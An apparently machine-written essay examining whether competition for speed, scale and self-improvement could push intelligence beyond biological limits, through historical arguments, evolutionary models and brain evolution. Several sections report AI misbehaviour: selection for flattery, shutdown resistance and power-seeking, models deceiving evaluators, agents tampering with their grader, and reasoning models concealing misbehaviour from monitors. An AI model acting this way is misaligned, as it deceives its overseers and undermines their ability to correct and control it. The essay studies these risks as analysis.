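# Could competition for speed, scale and self-improvement push intelligence beyond biological limits?

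## The claim and the premises it depends on

The claim is that competition could push intelligence beyond biological limits, which are the bounds on speed, size, energy use, copying and redesign that come from building a mind out of living cells. According to this argument, firms, states and lineages of machines compete, and the winners are those that think faster, run at larger scale and improve their own design. Living cells limit all three, so in the long run machines would do the most capable thinking instead of brains.

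Writers have made versions of this argument since the 1860s, and some AI researchers hold it today. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by reward), gave a four-step version in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. No single authority speaks for humanity; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and the most intelligent things around will in time gain resources and power. A slightly different division makes the argument easier to test:

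1. Cognitive systems (brains, AI models, the organisations that use them) vary, pass on their design, and compete.
2. Competition rewards speed, scale and the ability to improve one's own design.
3. Biology limits all three, and other substrates limit them much less.
4. No counter-pressure or deliberate restraint is strong enough to stop the shift.

The conclusion is that the most capable intelligence becomes non-biological. Speed here means how fast one chain of reasoning runs. Scale means how much computation and memory a system can use, and how many copies of itself it can run.

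A reader can reject any one premise and keep the rest. Premise 2 is doubtful if buyers mostly want low prices and reliability, and premise 3 is doubtful if machines reach their own limits just above the human level.

### The basic terms

Optimisation pressure is any process that favours designs that score well on some measure, by keeping or copying them more than others. A café owner who drops her worst-selling cake every month puts her menu under optimisation pressure. The menu drifts towards the cakes that sell best, which may not be the ones that taste best. AI training is similar in that a program repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) treats this adjustment as an inner loop. It treats deployment, the release of models into use, as an outer loop in which models that predict better replace those that predict badly.

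Selection is the change in a population that follows when some variants get more copies or more funding than others. If a gardener saves seed only from her sweetest tomatoes, her crop will be sweeter in ten summers, though no single plant has changed. A variant's fitness is the rate at which it gains copies or resources. For an AI model, that is largely the computing power people allot to it and its successors, so people still do the selecting, as the gardener does. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise states that, at least at first, humans will decide which AI systems get computing resources, and hence which lineages grow.

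The substrate is the physical material that carries out the thinking, such as neurons or silicon chips. Philosophers dispute whether a mind can move between substrates as a song can move from vinyl to a phone, but premise 3 requires only that a different substrate can perform the same tasks equally well. For example, a chess program can beat a grandmaster whether or not it consciously experiences the game.

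Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then do the same. A machinist has a similar loop if she uses her lathe to cut parts for a more accurate lathe, then uses that one to make a third. Her loop is partial because she does essential steps herself. It would be full only if the lathes could make better lathes without any human help.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, selection works on chance variation. In Lamarckian evolution, offspring inherit what a parent acquired in its lifetime. In agent-directed evolution, which has no close equivalent in living things, the system itself directs the changes. Such a system can also influence how fast it improves, which no animal lineage does intentionally.

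### Where the premises came from

Premise 1 goes back to the English writer Samuel Butler. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name "Cellarius". Butler traced all machines back to the lever, as a naturalist might trace animals to a common ancestor, and proposed that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shaped plants and animals. His example was the watch, which he said descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. The traits that competition favors depend on who is choosing, and timepieces shrank because people wanted ones they could carry.

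Butler expected machines to become supreme and keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. He thought they would treat people kindly because they would need them for repairs and for building new machines. He then called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun. The tone is half comic, but the remark is an early form of premise 4.

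Butler thought that machines breeding machines was a remote prospect. The idea appeared in fiction before it appeared in science. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929), in which machines design their own offspring and humanity dies out. The statistician I. J. Good turned the idea into an argument, first in the IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) and then in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

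Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This relies on the unstated premise that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If it designs better than they do, it can design something better than itself.

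This put self-improvement into premise 2, but Good's version needs no competition, since one machine in one laboratory would be enough. It also does not guarantee an explosion, because the argument supports one improvement and leaves open whether the next is harder to find. Growth equations address that question. Good estimated that the computer's pulse speed would likely be about a million times the brain's, and he still thought the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", so he was counting on scale as well as speed. He also judged it more probable than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and although they did not, the missed date does not refute the mechanism.

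The roboticist Hans Moravec made the change of substrate central to the story in *Mind Children* (1988). He called it a "genetic takeover". *Memetic Takeover* notes that the phrase came from A. G. Cairns-Smith, who argued that several had already occurred on Earth. In Moravec's account, humans inherit both genes and a growing body of culture, which they keep in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still depends on living people. Moravec wrote that the takeover is complete when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture can then pass from machine to machine, free of human biology and its limits.

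Moravec's criterion is useful because an observer can check who repairs the machines, who builds them and who designs the next ones. He expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, by 2028.

Early writers mostly assumed premise 4 without arguing for it. In *The Next Evolution*, a chapter of their history of self-replicating machines, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin report that most of the early writers they survey thought the evolution of ever more intelligent machines was inevitable. Only the playwright Karel Čapek engaged much with the idea that people might control how robots reproduce.

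The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that competition makes the singularity inevitable. He wrote that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". By the same reasoning, he argued that safety rules built into a machine would make it less able if they were strict enough to be safe, and human competition would then favour the more dangerous version. Both claims are about how people behave when they compete. Vinge cited no historical case of a ban that failed this way, so the claims need to be tested against what firms and governments have done.

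Vinge also complicated premise 3. Of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, one improves the human intellect by biological means and another joins people to computers so closely that the pair counts as superhuman. The leading system might then be partly biological, and Sutton likewise speaks of succession to AI or to "augmented humans". Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that if it could not be achieved, hardware progress would level off because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work.

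He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he separated three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the chapter, sets them out:

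- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it does best on tasks that split into parallel parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

In an example from the summary's notes, someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at the same time would find it only a bit sooner than one. Speed and scale are therefore not interchangeable, and evidence that machines have one is weak evidence about the other.

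Bostrom held that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time build the others. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed, which he doubted would ever reach human insight, seems to contradict this. The two views are compatible if a fast mind can build a better one only when it can already do the research. Bostrom's speed superintelligence meets that condition by definition, because it can do whatever a human can. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether AI systems can do AI research, and on how much of it they can do.

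### Three readings of the conclusion

The claim that the leading edge of intelligence becomes non-biological may mean that machines surpass brains in ability, that they displace people by doing most cognitive work, or that people lose control of the outcome. Vinge moved from greater ability to loss of control in one sentence, writing that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He may be right, but loss of control does not follow from greater ability alone.

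The claim that machines will surpass human intelligence depends mainly on premise 3. If silicon can support intelligence above the human level and somebody keeps building, machines will get there. A monopolist or a single government programme could do this without any rival. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists some of the advantages machines could have: faster input and output, thinking that speeds up with more computing power, the ability to move between computers, and exact copying of a system and everything it has learned. It judges a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, especially for groups of AI systems, and expects diminishing returns or hard limits on computing to set the eventual ceiling.

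On this reading, competition mostly affects when intelligence passes biological limits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how rivalry can bring in more investment and computing power and change how much research developers delegate to their models. In its illustrative runs, the time between the first AGI (roughly, human-level general AI) and the first superintelligence is about a quarter shorter under global competition than under competition among closed laboratories. Those runs use assumed settings, so they show how the mechanism could work but don't measure its actual effect.

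Premise 4 also does not have to hold forever for machines to surpass biological limits. Restraint only has to fail for long enough to build one system that does so, and a treaty signed the year after would not undo that.

Displacement requires stronger versions of premises 2 and 4. Employers and customers must choose the machine, task by task, on price as well as quality, and law, custom and taste must fail to keep people in their jobs year after year. Machines don't strictly have to surpass people to displace them, since a machine that does a job slightly worse at a hundredth of the cost may still replace the worker. A better machine may also go unused where the law requires a human signature. The early writers disagreed about what machine supremacy would do to human labour. Butler saw ever more people bound to tending machines, whereas Good in 1959 expected that people would no longer need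 to work.

The argument for loss of control needs premise 4 to hold over the long run, and it needs a fifth premise about what the winning systems do. They might pursue aims that people cannot correct, or people might hand over decisions and be unable to take them back. The founders of the argument differ most on this fifth premise. Butler expected machines to domesticate people and treat them kindly. Good called his machine the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often drop. Moravec wrote of a human race usurped by its own artificial progeny. Sutton's fourth step, that the most intelligent things gain resources and power, is a version of the fifth premise, and in the interview he asserts it more than he argues for it.

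Dan Hendrycks has tried to derive the fifth premise from competition, using an argument from natural selection. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a model to suggest that the premise does not follow automatically. The model starts with equal numbers of six types of AI, ranging from fully aligned with people to fully self-directed, and runs for 200 AI generations. The fully self-directed type disappears at the first shock, and a run of shocks favours the more aligned types for a while. In another setting, self-directed behaviour is penalised at first, and when conditions later stop favouring alignment, the mix of types still takes time to change. The simulation cannot predict which environment real AI systems will face, but it does show that the same process of selection can eliminate self-directed systems or spread them, depending on what people and circumstances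 penalise.

### What kinds of evidence bear on each premise

Premise 1 depends on evolutionary theory, which states the conditions a population must meet before selection can act on it, and on how laboratories build one model from another. Premise 2 depends on biological evidence about how often natural selection raised intelligence and with what trade-offs, and on economic models of whether self-improvement speeds up or fades. Measurements inside AI companies are also relevant to premise 2 because they show how much research the models already do.

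The evidence for premise 3 is physical and experimental. It includes signal speeds, energy and heat in brains and chips, and controlled tests of machines against people. The evidence for premise 4 is what firms and governments have done when speed and caution conflicted. Loss of control depends on premise 5, which requires evidence about how AI systems behave when they are able to act against instructions, and about whether the people in charge notice in time.

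## Evolutionary theory: what competition selects for

Evolutionary biologists work with a stricter version of premise 1. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin named three conditions that together suffice for natural selection:

- Individuals in a population differ in their traits.
- Offspring tend to resemble their parents in those traits.
- Individuals with some traits leave more offspring than individuals with others.

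The list does not mention genes or cells, so languages, companies and software can all meet its conditions. It also does not specify which traits will spread. That depends on what the environment favors, which is the subject of most of the dispute about AI and evolution.

### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that competition between firms and between armies may make selection shape AI more than any developer's intentions do. He also argued that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI agents of the future will be selfish even if some developers build considerate ones, because less considerate designs will outcompete them.

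He uses "selfish behaviour" to mean behaviour that spreads a design at the expense of others, and it requires no intent. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. This behaviour spread because flukes that did it left more offspring.

He argues that AI agents will vary because users want different things. A corporation and an army will each adapt agents to their own purposes, and several systems can work in parallel. The condition of variation would fail if one system pulled so far ahead that it had no rivals, which he considers unlikely. Software meets the condition of resemblance more easily than animals do, since a developer can copy a model exactly or adjust an old version. Even a model trained from scratch inherits a good deal, because laboratories reuse architectures, datasets and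 training environments that worked before.

Hendrycks illustrates differences in fitness with the history of web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer was protected because some websites required it and users could not remove it. It still lost users as more and more pages failed to load properly, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Its successor, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design therefore spread through people who installed it and through a competitor that imitated it, and AI designs can spread in both ways too.

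He expects several traits to spread, including usefulness. Seeming useful can also work, since a buyer who cannot check an answer will reward the one that sounds right, so a model that flatters its user may do better than one that corrects him. Resistance to shutdown also helps, because a firm choosing between two systems that do the same job will more readily drop the one it can remove in an afternoon than the one that runs its payroll. An agent that gathers money, access and influence can do more for its owner, so it is adopted more widely. Strict rules of conduct are a handicap, because an agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught.

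Usefulness and flattery can spread among AI systems through ordinary customers' choices, but resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of power can spread only if customers fail to notice them, or notice but cannot leave. Hendrycks expects competition to produce such customers, because firms that keep checking their AI systems will be slower than firms that stop.

He argues from history that AI has already lost safety properties under competition. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger, but people could not inspect how it chose its moves in the same way. Language models have since shown abilities that their developers did not anticipate. These examples are good evidence that developers will give up transparency for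 performance, but weak evidence of growing selfishness, since a program can become harder to understand without becoming more self-serving.

### Competition that removes what people value

Competition could also do harm without any selfish agents. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked what would happen if minds could run as software and compete freely for resources. In one scenario, they hand over one mental function after another to standard modules that do the job more efficiently. If the most efficient arrangement does not include consciousness, consciousness eventually disappears, leaving a highly advanced civilisation that contains nobody whose welfare matters. In another scenario, the minds stay conscious but stop playing, joking and making art, because these things take time from work. On this account, people enjoy such pastimes because they helped their ancestors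 survive or attract mates, but they may not continue to provide an advantage.

Bostrom argued that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes what the competition rewards. Sutton's version of the argument starts from the premise that no existing authority could adopt such a policy.

Both scenarios require competition so tight that any lineage that wastes anything dies out. Wealthy people and firms with secure markets waste a great deal and survive for a long time, so the scenarios apply to the very long run or a much harsher economy. Under such competition, greater intelligence would not necessarily be progress, because selection could push intelligence far past biological limits while removing most of what people admire in it.

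### Breeding and wild selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, because they don't breed dogs that attack people.

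Their framework comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as something that can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include:

- how faithfully offspring copy their parents
- whether small changes in design cause small changes in success
- how far success depends on an individual's own features and how far on luck
- whether special cells or parts handle reproduction, as eggs and sperm do in animals

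Empires are a marginal case because, although successful ones grow at the expense of their neighbours, they do not have offspring in any clear sense. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves without mutating.

AI development also differs from the standard case. Laboratories borrow ideas from each other, so a model has many "parents". Engineers can replace large parts of a design at once, whereas biological inheritance mostly changes in small steps. Most importantly, people with some understanding of the systems propose the variants and choose among them. Boudry and Friederich consider choosing the variants more important than proposing them, since a breeder can get tame animals even from random variation.

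Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet that test because people decide which models to develop, release and retire. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI systems evolve, then predicts traits that typically come from blind selection, where nobody chooses. He had set the difference aside because it matters little to biological theory, but they reply that it is decisive for predicting whether a system will be selfish.

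Domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Markets can also produce results that none of their participants wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond to this worry by citing two industries that became safer while firms competed. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power, which critics expected to grow more dangerous as operators cut costs, now causes very few deaths per unit of energy.

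The airline analogy has a weakness. Passengers on an unsafe airline bear the risk themselves, so they have good reason to avoid it, but a firm whose AI agent deceives third parties may profit from the deception and keep buying the agent. Liability law and regulation can correct this, as they did in aviation, but then the law produces the safety, rather than customer preference. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI has a far wider range of uses than a reactor, which makes its failures harder to foresee, and that its makers understand it less well. They compare today's developers to farmers who bred crops before anyone understood genetics and sometimes got poisonous potatoes.

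*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports their view. It argues that AI tends to be submissive or sycophantic because people select it for usefulness, and that the danger lies in chatbots that confirm people's unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks also expects flattery, so both camps predict that human selection will favour systems that please people. They disagree about whether those systems will also develop a drive for power.

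Breeding would become wild selection if people lost control of copying. AI systems would have to copy themselves without supervision, produce copies that differ, and compete for computing time and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous, because the survivors would probably resist shutdown. It could happen through human error or deliberately. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park in which robots fight for control of the factory that builds the next generation.

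Control over reproduction can also fade gradually. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates, which nobody ever decided to allow. If AI systems came to decide which experiments to run and which successors get computing power, people would gradually lose control of AI reproduction too.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that even this would be blind, since an advanced AI could plan its own development. But selection between lineages would continue even if each lineage planned ahead. Companies plan carefully, and some still lose to rivals whose plans, for whatever reason, made them grow faster. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language account of the paper, Boudry (2025) reports that the debate shifted both their views. He now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich worries less about evolution but still worries about other routes to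 disaster.

### The Price equation

Arguments by analogy cannot establish how strong each of these pressures is. The economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks on this point in April 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen asked to see the model behind that number, since biology and economics have many models that would suit the subject.

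He wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and he doubted that many people want a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can offer AI systems contracts like those economists call "principal-agent" contracts, in which one party pays another to act on its behalf. If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payoff, the right contract can in theory get it to do ideal work. A risk-averse agent will shirk to some extent. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection would then act against the shirking that contracts had failed to prevent.

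Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, supplied a model in April 2026. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* has room for Cowen's first assumption, because people set each program's fitness. It has no contracts. Harris begins with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\bar z(t+1)-\bar z(t)=\mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\langle f\rangle},\,z\right)+\sum_n x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}\,(z'_n-z_n)$$

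Here $z$ is the trait, $\bar z$ is its average in the population, $f$ is a type's fitness and $\langle f\rangle$ is the average fitness. The first term on the right, a covariance, is the effect of selection. It is positive if types with more of the trait tend to have above-average fitness. The second term is the effect of redesign, which changes the trait between parent and offspring. In that term, $x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}$ is the share of type $n$ after selection, and $z'_n$ is the average trait value among its offspring.

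Suppose half of all running chatbots flatter their users ($z=1$) and half do not ($z=0$). Users like flattery, so the flatterers have fitness 3 and the others fitness 1. Average fitness is 2, the covariance term is 0.25, and selection alone raises average flattery from 0.50 to 0.75. Now suppose developers try to reduce flattery by training the flatterers' successors down to $z=0.8$. The second term is then $0.75\times(-0.2)=-0.15$, so average flattery still rises, but only to 0.60. To lower the average from 0.50, developers would have to train those successors below about 0.67.

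If the trait is fitness and offspring are exact copies, the second term is zero. The change in average fitness equals the variance in fitness divided by the average, which is never negative. This is a version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem, and it is the best mathematical support for the idea that evolution always increases average fitness. It applies only if nothing changes between parent and offspring, so it does not cover systems that redesign themselves.

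To put premise 2 in this form, let $z$ be speed, the number of copies a system can run, or skill at AI research. Competition raises the average $z$ if systems with more of it receive more resources and redesign does not undo the gain. If buyers reward low prices instead, cheaper systems spread, and faster ones spread only to the extent that speed makes them cheaper.

The same bookkeeping shows how long selection takes. Take a variant that makes up 1% of a population and grows 5% faster per round than the rest. Its odds against the rest start at 1 to 99, and each round multiplies them by 1.05. It reaches half the population when $1.05^t=99$, which gives

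$$t=\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.05}\approx 94 \text{ rounds.}$$

That takes about 2,350 years at 25 years a round, roughly a human generation, but 23.5 years at three months a round, which would be quick for a new AI model.

Hendrycks expects much shorter rounds, with several AI generations within minutes. That could happen only if nobody had to approve each generation, so his estimate depends on people having given up control of the process. A bigger advantage would also shorten the time the variant needs. With an advantage of 50% per round, it needs about 11 rounds, or just under three years if each round takes three months. Both calculations assume that the rest of the population doesn't change. Since laboratories borrow from each other, a useful trait can spread faster than the lineage in which it first appeared.

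### A tree of programs

Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but a self-designing AI might produce a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore uses an infinite tree instead of the usual picture of a population moving across a landscape. Each point on the tree is a program, and each branch leads to a successor that the program might design. The tree can have a vast number of branches, since the number of programs that fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Program $m$ designs successor $n$ with probability $Q_{nm}$. People control fitness by allotting computing power, but they do not control $Q$, because the programs themselves determine which successors they design.

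In such a tree, immediate success can mislead. What decides the outcome is the lineage exponent, a lineage's average growth factor per round over the long run. If $Z_n(s)$ is the total size of program $n$'s descendants after $s$ rounds, the exponent is

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}.$$

A lineage whose exponent is higher than that of everything else put together eventually takes over, and the rest shrinks towards a zero share. (Some lineages fluctuate too wildly to have a single exponent, and for them the model uses an upper and a lower value.)

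For example, suppose lineages A and B both begin at size 1. Lineage A's fitness starts at 2, then drops to 1 and stays there. Lineage B's fitness starts at 1, then rises to 1.5 and stays there.

| After round | Size of lineage A | Size of lineage B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 38.4 |

Lineage B overtakes lineage A in the third round and makes up 95% of the total after the tenth. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, so A's early lead makes no difference in the end. A is like a brilliant model whose successors are no better than it is, while B is like a model that starts out ordinary but designs better successors. This is the clearest theoretical support for the self-improvement part of premise 2, because over enough rounds the ability to design good successors matters more than being good now.

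This support is limited in practice because the model lets a lineage become very small without disappearing. A real company that funded only its best AI system would have cancelled lineage B after the first round, when B was half the size of its rival.

Selection does not guarantee that fitness will rise. Harris gives the example of a tree without side branches, in which each program designs a single successor that is worse than itself. Each generation has only one program, so there are no alternatives to select from, and fitness can fall to zero.

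A guarantee requires further assumptions. A weak assumption is that each program has at least a fixed chance, $\eta$, of designing a successor as fit as itself. The population's long-run growth factor then cannot fall below $\eta$ times the best reachable fitness, although average fitness may rise and fall forever. A stronger assumption, "η-locking", is that at least a fraction $\eta$ of each program's offspring are locked copies, which have the same fitness as their parent and produce only more copies of themselves. A laboratory would do something similar if it archived every model and kept the archived versions in service.

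If locking holds and reachable fitness has an upper bound, average fitness converges to that bound and nearly all programs end up close to it. Once a good program exists, its locked copies keep multiplying at its rate. Less fit programs multiply more slowly, and unlocked programs with high fitness lose some of their offspring to the locked group in every round.

The locked copies also become almost the entire population, so in the one case where the mathematics guarantees the best reachable result, nearly every surviving program has stopped redesigning itself. This complicates the argument about self-improvement. The theorem does not determine the upper bound, which could be far above human ability or below it, depending on physics and engineering.

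If fitness has no upper bound, average fitness reaches higher and higher values, but the population may never settle. A new program can outgrow everything before it while most of its own offspring fail, so a large share of the population may have no fitness at all in any round. This matters if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe. Harris finds that rising fitness offers no reassurance in that case.

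### Deception and the people who judge

People may reward something other than what benefits them. Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum $f=f_u+f_d$, where $f_u$ comes from real usefulness and $f_d$ from deceiving its evaluators. Under locking and with bounded fitness, both parts rise to their maximum, provided that some reachable programs come close to both maxima at once. This is because the sum cannot reach its maximum if either part falls short.

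Boudry and Friederich's critics argued that a system that understood how people select it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich replied that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that the deception would have to grow over many generations without designers noticing it and breeding against it. In Harris's model, however, deception needs no initial selfishness. It grows because evaluators unwittingly reward it, just as shoppers who judge tomatoes by colour get redder tomatoes whether or not they taste better. The model does not answer the second half of the reply, because its evaluators never change their criteria in response to what they see. It also predicts only deception, and a system can mislead its evaluators without wanting to rule them.

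Experiments give this qualified support. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied AI agents that revise their own strategies while competing in a bidding game, and found that deceptive strategies emerged, intensified and became stable. Bluffing is an advantage in bidding, so the finding may not apply to work in which customers can check the result. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats evaluation as the source of selection pressure, which it measures by how much a model's score counts when developers decide whether to reuse its data or architecture in the next generation.

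Harris suggests that purely automated tests might reduce selection for deceiving people, because there would be no human judgement to manipulate. He adds that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes a similar case from 2026, in which roughly 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation spent much of their activity on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

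### Whether human favour is enough

Cowen relied on people's preferences to keep AI systems pleasant, and Butler had relied on the machines' dependence on people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao use a model to study when such dependence protects people. In the model, an aligned AI uses some of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed AI uses all of its resources to copy itself.

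An aligned lineage gains no advantage over its rivals from serving people alone. If its service makes people richer and they spend more on AI in general, its rivals share the benefit without providing the service. But systems of one lineage share the same weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable many of them at once. If people repair the systems that have served them well and neglect the others, past service helps a lineage recover from such disasters, although providing it slows the lineage's growth in good times.

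The insurance works only if people can tell which systems served them. Below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all. AI systems must also continue to need human repair. Once they can restore themselves well enough, even perfect human judgement does not help. Growth in the AI population can have a similar effect without new technology, because a fixed amount of human help must cover more systems. People may also lose interest in judging, because it takes effort and even those who do none of it benefit.

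In the model, penalties work only within a narrow range. If they are too weak, self-directed behaviour is still advantageous. If they are too strong, a lineage does better by faking compliance or evading control than by complying. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour and kept doing it.

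Even where selection favours some alignment, there may be too little of it for the human population to survive. The model also contains a safeguard close to Butler's idea. While AI systems need people to recover from failures, a shrinking human population leaves them more exposed to those failures. Under the model's assumptions, they therefore cannot drive people to extinction unless they become able to recover without human help.

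### What the models leave to observation

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. Programs in it do not communicate, form alliances or respond to what people and rival programs do. Lineages cannot merge or reuse each other's code, although Boudry and Friederich found that borrowing between laboratories is one of the main features of real AI development. The theorems describe what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, so they do not predict when these outcomes would occur.

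Theory of this kind can show which outcomes follow from which conditions, but evidence is needed to establish whether those conditions hold. If systems that design better successors keep receiving resources, they will eventually make up most of the population. If evaluators reward systems for appearing better, systems will come to appear better.

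## Biological evidence: how natural selection raised intelligence and what limits brains

Animal brains provide the longest record of how competition affects intelligence. We can use this record to test what premise 2 says about speed and scale, but not self-improvement, because no animal lineage deliberately redesigns its own brain. Premise 3 also draws on animal brains, using biologists' measurements of how fast neurons signal, how much energy they use and how much space they need.

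### How often selection raised intelligence

The most dramatic case is the hominins, humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. The earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, and the average for *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 millilitres in the late Old Stone Age. This fourfold increase took about seven million years, an average growth of about 0.0005% per generation, assuming 25-year generations.

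Hominin brains grew at an uneven pace. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 fossil skulls. Because the skulls' dates, body sizes and relationships are uncertain, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different datasets and family trees. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within individual species, faster in later species than in early ones, and fastest in Neanderthals. Since the pace differed so much between species, they reject the idea that one weak, constant pressure acted throughout human evolution.

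*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes this picture of gradual growth within species, because the fossils often show long periods without growth. There is more agreement that brain growth accelerated. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compared four models of hominin brain growth, and the best fit combined a trend towards larger brains with a rising rate.

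If intelligence fed back on itself, we would expect brain size to increase at an accelerating rate. Larger brains allow better tools and richer language, and living among skilled toolmakers and talkers may then favor even larger brains. Püschel and colleagues consider their result consistent with such a loop, but skull sizes alone can't establish it. Average brain size has since fallen from its peak, so any such loop has stopped enlarging brains.

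Some hominins kept small brains until quite recently. *Homo floresiensis* stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives its brain volume as about 430 cubic centimetres, close to that of a great ape, although the species made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, whose brain volume was 465 to 610 cubic centimetres, lived in southern Africa while Neanderthals lived further north.

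High intelligence has also evolved outside the human line. *The Cosmic Zoo* defines intelligence as the ability to use experience to anticipate the future, and concludes that it evolved independently in several major groups of animals once nervous systems existed. Corvids, the family of crows and ravens, are one example. Their ancestors separated from those of mammals about 320 million years ago, yet *Time in mind* reports that corvids and great apes both have memory for particular events, flexible planning and complex social understanding. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* supports the comparison, and adds that primates have more neurons than other mammals with brains of the same size, so brain volume is only a rough guide to ability.

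Birds and mammals probably evolved the circuits behind their intelligence separately, rather than inheriting them from a common ancestor. The best evidence so far comes from a series of studies in the journal Science, described in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025). One of them, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025), compared brain cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, the cells that quieten other neurons, with mice and reptiles, so the new circuits apparently evolved partly from old components.

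The ancestors of cephalopods, such as octopuses and cuttlefish, separated from ours over 550 million years ago. Cephalopod brains have no hippocampus, which mammals rely on to remember events, yet cuttlefish can remember where and under what conditions a signal led to a reward. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* points out that cephalopods learn well despite having little social life. The demands of living in groups, a popular explanation for primate intelligence, therefore cannot be the only cause of intelligence.

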